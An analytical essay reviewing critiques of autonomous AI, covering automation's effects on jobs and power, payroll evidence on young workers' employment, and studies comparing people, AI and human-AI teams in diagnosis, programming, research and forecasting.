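An employer can have complete control over an AI agent and use it to replace half the staff. Testing how well users can watch and correct the agent would not reveal these job losses, because the people who lose their jobs aren't the users. Siddarth and colleagues were concerned with everyone a machine affects. They argued that the leading labs' pursuit of autonomous AI costs workers income, gives power to a small group of engineers and is based on a mistake about intelligence.

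### From competition and autonomy to centralization

"How AI Fails Us" calls its target "actually existing AI". The phrase plays on "actually existing socialism", a name for what the Soviet bloc practiced as opposed to what socialist theory promised. The paper sets out to criticize what OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI lab were doing and hoping for in 2021, leaving aside speculation about what AGI might be.

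They attribute three commitments to these labs. The first is human competition, the aim of building machines that match people and then surpass them. The second is autonomy, which treats a machine's independence from human input and oversight as a sign of its intelligence. The third is centralization, which puts capital and decisions in the hands of a few engineers.

On this account, centralization is a side effect of labs wanting credit for a machine that is intelligent by itself. Every person who helps the machine weakens a lab's claim, while computers and data "inside the box" don't, so the lab spends more on computers and data and involves fewer people. Siddarth and colleagues point to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which was nearly $7 million for each of its roughly 150 employees. They say that Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the staff of the state planning agency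 Gosplan, gives roughly the same ratio.

The comparison is less striking than it sounds. Norway's sovereign wealth fund was managing more than $1 trillion at the time with several hundred employees, or over $1 billion each. However, the fund mostly buys shares and doesn't decide what companies make, so it has less say over each dollar than OpenAI had. The labs also had a reason to centralize unrelated to how they defined intelligence. By 2020 researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power. A company that only wanted to build the best possible aid for translators, with a person approving every sentence, would have had the same reason to train one very large model.

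Glen Weyl, one of the seven authors, had earlier made a related argument with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), they called AI a "perilous belief" that overlooks human agency. They used the term for the idea that technology from a small technical elite should replace people, not for a particular set of algorithms. This helps explain how Siddarth and colleagues can call deep neural networks useful and AI dangerous in the same paper. The WIRED article opens with the common worry that China will win a race to superhuman intelligence because it collects data without the West's concern for privacy. Siddarth and colleagues think racing would be self-defeating because both sides would end up with central control.

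### Why near-human machines may do the most harm

Labs often measure progress by comparing machines with people. Siddarth and colleagues think this directs research to the point where a new machine does the most harm for the least benefit. They compare that point to the "uncanny valley" in animation, where audiences like figures more as they become more realistic, but start to dislike them when they are almost lifelike.

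A small example shows the economics. Suppose an office pays someone $20 an hour to process forms, and this person's next-best option is worth only $15 an hour. Such gaps can arise because employers sometimes pay above the going rate to keep good staff. Here is what happens when a machine can do an hour's work at various costs:

| Cost of the machine | Employer gains | Worker loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
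| $25 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $19 | $1 | $5 | −$4 |
| $15 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $5 | $15 | $5 | +$10 |

Nobody buys the machine at $25, but at $19 it is just good enough to replace the worker, who loses five times what the employer saves. If engineers then cut the cost to $5, this does no further harm, because the worker has already left.

So the claim about near-human machines is right, given imperfect labor markets, but it's an odd argument against trying to surpass people. The net loss becomes a net gain as machines improve further, so by this arithmetic it is better to reach that point quickly than to stop at $19. Siddarth and colleagues also write that machines well above human level are not significant substitutes for labor. But such machines can replace workers completely, and only improvements beyond that point displace nobody. The worker in the last row of the table is still $5 an hour worse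 off unless someone compensates them.

AlphaFold is the paper's example of better research. Computers were already better than people at predicting the shapes of proteins, and the predictions help medical scientists with work that a computer can't do alone. AlphaFold does complement human work, but it came from DeepMind, one of the three labs the paper criticizes, and it makes its predictions without human supervision. It is complementary because of the task DeepMind chose, which is a reason to choose tasks carefully but doesn't settle whether autonomy or centralization is a problem.

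Siddarth and colleagues also criticize the focus on competing with humans. They argue that a machine can pass a Turing test because the judge has become worse at judging, so the test can reward people for thinking less of themselves. They also object that OpenAI's goal of outperforming people at "economically valuable work" takes today's economy as given, even though some of today's highly paid skills, such as programming, would have meant nothing a few generations ago.

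### Displacement and reinstatement

Much of the economic case comes from Acemoglu's work with fellow economist Pascual Restrepo. They distinguish between displacement, in which machines take over tasks from people, and reinstatement, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Suppose an insurance office earns $1 million a year from ten equally valuable tasks. People do seven of them and receive $700,000, and the rest goes to the owners of the machines. Then the office automates two more tasks. (The figures are illustrative.)

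| | Revenue | Wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 million | $700,000 | 70% |
| Machines take over two tasks | $1 million | $500,000 | 50% |
| They do, and lower prices raise revenue by 40% | $1.4 million | $700,000 | 50% |
| They do, and people start $400,000 worth of new work | $1.4 million | $900,000 | 64% |

Revenue grows to $1.4 million in the last two cases, but the staff earn $200,000 more if the growth comes from new work, such as advising customers on how to prevent floods. If no new work appears, automation in this example has to raise revenue by at least 40 percent to keep total wages from falling. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for machines that replace people without improving production much, such as self-checkout kiosks that don't work well.

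Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated these effects from data on American industries. They attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Siddarth and colleagues report that displacement and reinstatement had roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987. They also cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the later rise in wage inequality.

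This is good evidence that automation can hurt workers, but it has little to do with the labs' goals. Siddarth and colleagues concede that the tools now called AI came after this automation, but they link the two through a robotics tradition they trace to the AI of the 1980s. However, General Motors already had a robot arm on its assembly line in 1961, and building an arm that repeats a programmed movement is hardly an attempt to build an autonomous mind.

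Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed AI directly in another paper from 2019, *The Wrong Kind of AI?* They argued that AI can either automate existing tasks or create new ones, and that companies were putting too much effort into automation. A school, for example, could use AI to find out what each pupil struggles with, and might then need more teachers to help them.

### The Turing trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), a Stanford economist, argued in *The Turing Trap* that companies neglect new tasks that could benefit workers because of the incentives of three groups. He contrasted automation, which replaces labor, with augmentation, which lets people do things they never could before.

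Technologists like to copy human abilities because a person who can do a task proves that it is possible. A professor choosing a graduate student's project can't be as sure about a task that nobody has ever done. Businesspeople like automation because labor is usually their largest cost, and they can use a machine for one task and check whether results improve. Brynjolfsson's counterexample is Amazon, with which Jeff Bezos reinvented the bookshop. Putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops would have saved him only a little money.

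Policymakers add to the imbalance through taxes. Brynjolfsson imagined two companies that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate taxes, but only the company with employees also generates payroll and income taxes on wages. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. He wanted to tax both at the same rate, and thought there was a case for taxing wages less than capital.

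He also argued that automation can raise living standards only so far. If Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job of the time, including herding sheep, weaving tunics and bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

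But if Daedalus's machines had automated his own work of inventing as well as pottery, they might have gone on to discover antibiotics, and the limit on living standards would have disappeared. Automated invention was a remote possibility in 2022, but it is harder to set aside now that AI is proving open conjectures and designing proteins. Brynjolfsson's worry about who gets the benefits doesn't depend on this limit, and would be more serious without it.

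He views humanlike AI more favorably than Siddarth and colleagues do. He expects it to bring enormous wealth and a better understanding of our own minds, and he doesn't want to slow technology down.

### When a helpful tool costs jobs

Augmentation can also put people out of work. Suppose 100 translators each produce 2,000 words a day, and a new tool lets each produce 4,000 while still deciding the final wording. If customers want the same 200,000 words a day, translation agencies need only 50 translators. If lower prices raise demand to 300,000 words, agencies need 75, and employment grows only if demand more than doubles.

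Higher productivity can also increase employment. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much farther in an hour, but Brynjolfsson notes that demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Automating one task can also leave workers with many others. He reports that software may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but that the job has 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues studied 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

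Whether people lose jobs depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which a lab can't tell from its software. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that complements and substitutes are hard to tell apart in practice. He therefore prefers broad tax incentives and support for training to rules about particular technologies.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that AI is so-so automation. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a review of their book *Power and Progress*, he argues that companies will adopt AI only when the gains are large, because adopting it is hard, and he cites tools that made programmers as much as 50 percent more productive. He also sees no evidence that employers are short-sighted about what their staff contribute. Hospitals ignored AI experts' advice to stop training radiologists, and demand for radiologists rose after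 2016. He is persuasive about hospitals, but a large gain in productivity doesn't settle what happens to jobs, as the translators show.

In 2021 Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* published an essay by Acemoglu with ten replies. MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken* quotes his complaint that the current path "automates work to an excessive degree while refusing to invest in human productivity". Several respondents questioned whether redirecting technology was the right remedy, including Aaron Benanav in "Technology-Focused Solutions Won't Work" and Brynjolfsson in "The Problem Is Wages, Not Jobs".

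Another respondent in Boston Review thought that Acemoglu had dismissed redistribution too easily by considering a world where most people need it. If only 15 or 20 percent lost their work, the cost would be manageable. If one worker in five lost their job and received 60 percent of an average wage, the other four could pay for it with 15 percent of theirs, even without a tax on the owners of the machines. Acemoglu admitted that his own plan faced "formidable challenges", so redistribution could be the better option even if it is difficult too. According to Boston Review's summary of his final response, he maintained that it was not too late to use technology to create jobs.

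### What payroll records show

Economists have since studied how generative AI affects employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. In data through July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Employers had mostly cut back on hiring beginners,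 and there was no sign that young people already in exposed jobs were leaving or losing them more often.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its AI model, Claude, for tasks from each occupation. The data separate conversations in which Claude does a task for someone (automation) from those in which it helps them do it (augmentation). Among workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Augmentation had no clear association with employment growth in this group, but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers in their forties.

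This is roughly what one would expect from *The Turing Trap*, but it complicates an argument about research goals, because people used the same model, Anthropic's Claude, both to replace work and to assist with it. Claude's effect on jobs seems to depend a good deal on how people use it after it has been trained. Perhaps a lab that rejected autonomy would have built something less suitable for replacing beginners. Economists can't check this, because they have no data on a labor market in which the labs pursued another goal to compare with today's.

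It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) calls the results descriptive, and the main paper gives several reasons for caution. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The smaller figure might mean that something else hurt graduates' employment, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or language models may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

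The pandemic also makes the decline in exposed occupations harder to interpret, because they did unusually well in 2020. They have since fallen about 30 points in relative terms. The first 13 points reversed the 2020 boom, and the other 17 took them below their level before it. The payroll sample may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed groups of young workers, while a large government survey shows a gap of about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

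Studies from France and Canada also suggest caution about concluding that AI displaces workers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which AI can't easily explain. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI was substantially cutting hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

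Workers' share of American income has fallen too. The International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. But Siddarth and colleagues themselves describe a decline that started decades before ChatGPT. The share also falls whenever profits grow faster than wages, so a boom in computer chip sales could lower it even if no machine replaced a worker.

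### Is intelligence social?

Siddarth and colleagues describe intelligence as the capacity to solve useful problems and make plans. They reject autonomy on the grounds that this capacity belongs mainly to groups, rather than because of any effect on wages. Anatomically modern humans, for example, improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering knowledge.

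They also argue from computing that most worthwhile objectives are too complicated for any single system to define, let alone achieve, so it helps to communicate with other systems and people. They say that a student's preferences over one semester's course schedules would not fit on all the computers on the planet. That looks like an exaggeration. A student who picks 5 courses out of 1,000 has about 8 trillion possible schedules, and a score for each would fit on a few hard drives. The claim works only if students can take almost any number of courses at once. Still, no student could think about 8 trillion schedules, so it is sensible to ask a friend which lecturers are good.

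The argument shows that intelligence has social origins and that help is often worth having, but not that an intelligent system needs help at every step. A mathematician who learned everything from other people can still spend a month alone on a proof. Similarly, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, but it doesn't need their help with each new prediction.

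Siddarth and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the word "autonomy" hides people's work. Large models depend on people who write, label and check data, and most of them get neither credit nor a say. It is fair to ask whether these people should get a share of the revenue, even if the finished model needs no further help from them.

### Planners and owners

Siddarth and colleagues rewrite the labs' slogans to show what worries them about the labs. DeepMind's becomes "Solve central planning", followed by trusting the planners to decide how to solve everything else. They argue that Soviet planners could not take in all the local details their plans required, so the planners pursued narrow targets with disastrous results. In practice, people other than the planners made many of the decisions. On this view, a few engineers who optimize a few measures for everyone would fail in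 the same way.

One weakness of the analogy is that Gosplan told factories what to produce, whereas a lab that sells access to a model lets millions of customers decide how to use it. The lab may still have far too much power because it sets the price and the rules, but that power is more like a monopolist's than a planner's.

Brynjolfsson's account of power starts from the fact that most useful knowledge has been in people's heads. An experienced claims adjuster can ask for more money, or for a say in how the office works, because the knowledge leaves when the adjuster does. Once the same knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and do without the adjuster. Workers then lose income, and they are trapped because they also lose the ability to bargain for a better arrangement. The government could share out the profits, but people who depend on the payments would be in a weak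 position if the owners wanted to end them. He compares this with free trade, whose supporters promised to compensate the losers and largely didn't.

The payroll records fit this account fairly well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on practical experience. Only the result for experience held after they adjusted for education.

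The two accounts of power also conflict. Siddarth and colleagues expect centralization to fail because local knowledge can't reach the center, while Brynjolfsson fears it will succeed because machines can now collect that knowledge. Each may be right about a different kind of knowledge, but it matters which kind is larger. If central systems keep failing, their owners will still need other people, who will keep some of their bargaining power.

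Building tools for people doesn't prevent companies from concentrating power either. Siddarth and colleagues name personal computing, search engines and social networking as technologies that came from alternative visions. Microsoft and Google augmented people in the sense that their products helped them write, calculate and find things. American courts nevertheless found that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, and that Google had done the same in search.

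Social networks raise a further problem for the argument. Siddarth and colleagues blame systems that maximize engagement for political polarization, and say that Facebook's systems helped fuel a genocide in Myanmar. They attribute these harms to AI's tendency to turn complicated questions into optimization problems rather than to the profit motive, because clicks are a crude measure that correlates poorly with customer satisfaction or lasting profit. But a program that ranks posts isn't designed to match a human mind, and Jordan himself had credited recommendation systems to statistics and related fields. It is hard to see how the labs' pursuit of humanlike autonomy could be responsible for them.

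### Digital plurality

Siddarth and colleagues want many approaches at once, which they call "digital plurality", because they think a single replacement for the labs' vision would be another form of centralization. In their view, technology should complement people and institutions, let people help set goals as well as reach them, and develop through many projects that build on each other. Communities whose data go into a model should have a say in its design and a share of any profits, and companies should report how their technology affects the distribution of power, as many now report on their environmental impact.

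Taiwan is their most ambitious example. Activists there built online platforms for public consultation, and one of them, Audrey Tang, became the country's digital minister. On the platform vTaiwan, people have used software to vote on each other's short statements about a policy. The software sorts through thousands of votes, groups people who vote alike, and highlights statements that different groups support. People then decide what to do about these patterns. Siddarth and colleagues report that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens have used vTaiwan or a similar platform, Join. They also cite an estimate that Wikipedia accounts for nearly half of the value of Google searches, on a budget several orders of magnitude smaller than Google's.

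Some of their other examples are harder to separate from what they oppose. They praise eBird, which has collected more than a billion bird records from volunteers, and Merlin, an app that uses deep learning to help people identify the birds they see. Merlin is useful because it identifies birds nearly as well as expert birdwatchers do. They also approve of Copilot, which OpenAI helped develop to suggest code to programmers. In 2025, about four years after Copilot began assisting programmers, GitHub, which sells it, added an agent that does some of their work by completing a programming task by itself and returning the code for a person to review.

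Siddarth and colleagues say they can't measure the overall value of digital plurality because existing research programs aren't designed to measure it. They think there is enough scattered evidence to justify more investment. That seems reasonable for projects as cheap as Wikipedia. Their argument is less helpful to a government that has to choose between funding twenty civic platforms and one large model that those platforms might use.

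## Do people working with AI do better than people or AI alone?

Augmentation would be easier to defend if it also produced the best work, and many of its supporters expect it to. They reason that a person contributes judgment and knowledge of the situation, a computer contributes speed and memory, and a well-designed combination should outperform either one alone.

This prediction conflates two claims. Researchers say that AI *augments* people when they do better with it than without it, and that there is *synergy* when the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Engelbart could ignore the difference because no computer in 1962 could have designed a house by itself. The difference matters once a machine can do the whole job, because a person can then do much better with AI than without it but still do worse than the AI alone.

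Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give an example. Participants in an experiment looked at a hotel review and an AI system's verdict on whether it was fake, then gave a verdict of their own. Others did the same with pictures of birds. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks, but the results differed:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
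|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's scores by 14 points for reviews and 9 for birds, so it augmented them on both tasks. But there was synergy only for birds, where people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. A website that checks 1,000 reviews would get 730 right by using the AI alone, and 690 by having people make the final decision with the AI's help.

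### More than 100 experiments

These experiments are among 106 whose results Vaccaro and colleagues combined statistically in a meta-analysis. The 106 came out between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes, measured with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI outscored people without it by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But the combinations fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall depended on the task and on who was better at it:

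| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as they did with the hotel reviews. In a creation task, they produce open-ended work such as a text or an image. Creation tasks showed an average gain, but they supplied only 34 effect sizes, too few to establish that the gain was real. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide between a person and AI, because the person can think of what a picture should show and let AI fill in the details.

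The last two rows are discouraging for augmentation in the long run. Combinations did well on tasks where people were better than the AI, and there are fewer such tasks every year.

Part of the overall loss may come from comparing the combination with whichever scored higher, the people or the AI. Suppose each is right 70 percent of the time, and an experiment measures each rate with a typical error of 3 points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 71.7 percent, so a combination that is also right 70 percent of the time will seem to lose 1.7 points on average. But this effect is small where the AI was much stronger than the person, which is where combinations lost the most.

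Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. As before, people did better with AI than without it, by an effect size of 0.53, but combinations did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

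Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of AI alone, so in more than nine out of ten comparisons, no one could tell whether the person made the AI's results worse. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

### When should a person overrule the machine?

In more than 95 percent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. That person can change the result only by overruling the AI, which either corrects a mistake or spoils a right answer. In 1,000 hotel reviews, people spoiled 40 more answers than they corrected. In 1,000 bird pictures, they corrected 170 more than they spoiled, so they must have corrected at least 170 of the AI's 270 mistakes.

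A little algebra shows how good a person's judgment has to be. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the AI is right with probability a. The person overrules a share q of its right answers and a share p of its wrong ones. The combination is then right with probability

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p

which is higher than a only if p/q is greater than a/(1 − a). In other words, the person has to be a certain number of times likelier to overrule a wrong answer than a right one, and the number climbs steeply as the AI improves:

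| Accuracy of AI alone | p/q must be higher than |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

If an AI is 90 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions, a person who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and overrules one in ten at random will lower the accuracy to 82 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues mention over-reliance, in which people accept the AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance, in which they reject its right ones. Over-reliance makes p too low, and under-reliance makes q too high. Over-reliance can make people less accurate than they would have been without advice, but it can't by itself make the combination less accurate than the AI, because someone who accepts every answer gets the AI's score. When people make a strong system less accurate, they do so by rejecting its right answers.

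People often have no basis for deciding when to trust the AI. For example, when a person and an AI are given the same hotel review, the AI is better at interpreting it. People can add more when they have information the AI lacks, such as that the hotel was closed for repairs in the week the reviewer describes. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are worse at judging when to trust it.

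### Doctors and language models

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that AI hardly improved doctors' diagnoses. They gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use the language model GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference works. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when a doctor was using it.

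The setup somewhat favored GPT-4. The researchers wrote its instructions when it worked alone, while the doctors had to work out for themselves what to ask it. The cases were written summaries, so the doctors also couldn't examine a patient and notice something the summary left out.

A later study combined the answers differently. It pooled medical diagnoses that people and AI models had made separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the analysis, which covered over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only medical professionals or only models, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes.

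Pooling answers helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If three advisers are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80 percent when they all make the same mistakes. A doctor who reads the model's answer first may repeat its mistakes, which reduces the benefit of pooling. But getting separate answers means paying a doctor to diagnose every case, including the easy ones.

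Dividing the work may be cheaper. Suppose the AI correctly judges 95 percent of one half of the hotel reviews and 51 percent of the other, or 73 percent overall. People who are right 55 percent of the time on every kind of review would lower accuracy on the first half, but giving them only the second half raises the total to 75 percent. This requires a way to tell which reviews are hard before anyone knows the answers.

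Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The 2026 analysis found that combinations with some division of labor did better than those without it, whether measured against people alone or against the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. People also benefited more when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis.

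### Programmers, support agents and social scientists

Most experiments use short tasks that researchers made up. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported on two trials in which programmers did their own work. In the earlier trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the Claude models of early 2025.

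The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18 percent for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

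Leaving out even one such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and an eleventh that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45 percent. If the developer withholds the eleventh task, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found some support for this worry. The speedup was 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

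METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, speeding up a program that trains a language model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in 8, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The study was a small pilot, and because the ratio compares two models, it doesn't show how much the people contributed.

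In ordinary workplaces, AI has helped more clearly with individual tasks than with finished products. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

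Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than software output. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* likewise reports that developers with AI wrote much more code without releasing correspondingly more software.

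Research may have similar holdups. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which 400 social scientists got free access to Claude Code, which writes and runs programs. After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. Free access also increased AI use only modestly, with 42 percent of those who got it using AI for analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more than the rest, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

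### When AI works without people

These workplace studies test augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. They don't show whether the person still improves on what the AI would produce alone, and the answer can change whenever the AI changes.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI on two jobs that Licklider had assigned to people: framing hypotheses and judging results. It has eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. A person or an AI model designs experiments and interprets the results, and a separate AI model writes and runs the code.

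Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The confidence interval was wide (1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

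So an expert directing an AI programmer did worse than an AI directing an AI programmer. This counts against Licklider's division of labor, but it doesn't rule out synergy, since no expert and model designed experiments together. They might have helped each other. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run to check a result.

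The problems also suited the models because every attempt got a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. TasteVal supplied the problems, so it didn't test whether models can find good ones.

There is some evidence that people are still better at judging research ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. This test favors researchers because it measures agreement with them, but Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better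 studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Forecasting is a good place to compare people and AI, because nobody knows the answers until later. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI programs, or bots. It combines the forecasts of ten leading bots and scores the two teams against each other. A score of 0 means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

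| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the professionals gave a 60 percent chance to an outcome that later happened, the bots gave it 49 percent. At −0.26, the bots would give it 59.8 percent. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) calls the summer difference far too small to be statistically significant.

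Other comparisons also indicate that the gap has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute titled its July 2026 finding *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*; superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In August, bots held five of the top ten places, including the lead, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

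Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. These contests haven't settled whether a mixed team of professionals and bots would win. In spring, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the bots seemed relatively strong on questions with numerical answers. This suggests that professionals and bots make different mistakes, which is why the mixed groups of doctors and models succeeded. Anyone building such a team would have to choose its members carefully, because a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten.

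### Mastery, responsibility and creativity

Shneiderman could reply that accuracy is only one aim. He also wants technology to support people's mastery, responsibility and creativity, which a system can do without producing the most accurate answers.

This is clearly right about mastery. People don't give up the piano because a player piano makes fewer mistakes. A hospital might accept slightly slower diagnoses now to have skilled doctors in ten years, particularly since people who only watch a machine tend to lose the ability to take over from it. But a person can use AI all day and learn very little, so mastery has to be measured separately. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

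Responsibility is a weaker reason to have a person make every decision, because someone can be responsible for a system without deciding each case. A hospital is responsible for its blood tests although no doctor recalculates the results, and Shneiderman's own control centers work in much the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the 2024 paper that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But if requiring a person to make the final decision leads to 40 more wrong diagnoses in every 1,000, supporters of the rule should explain to patients what they get in return.

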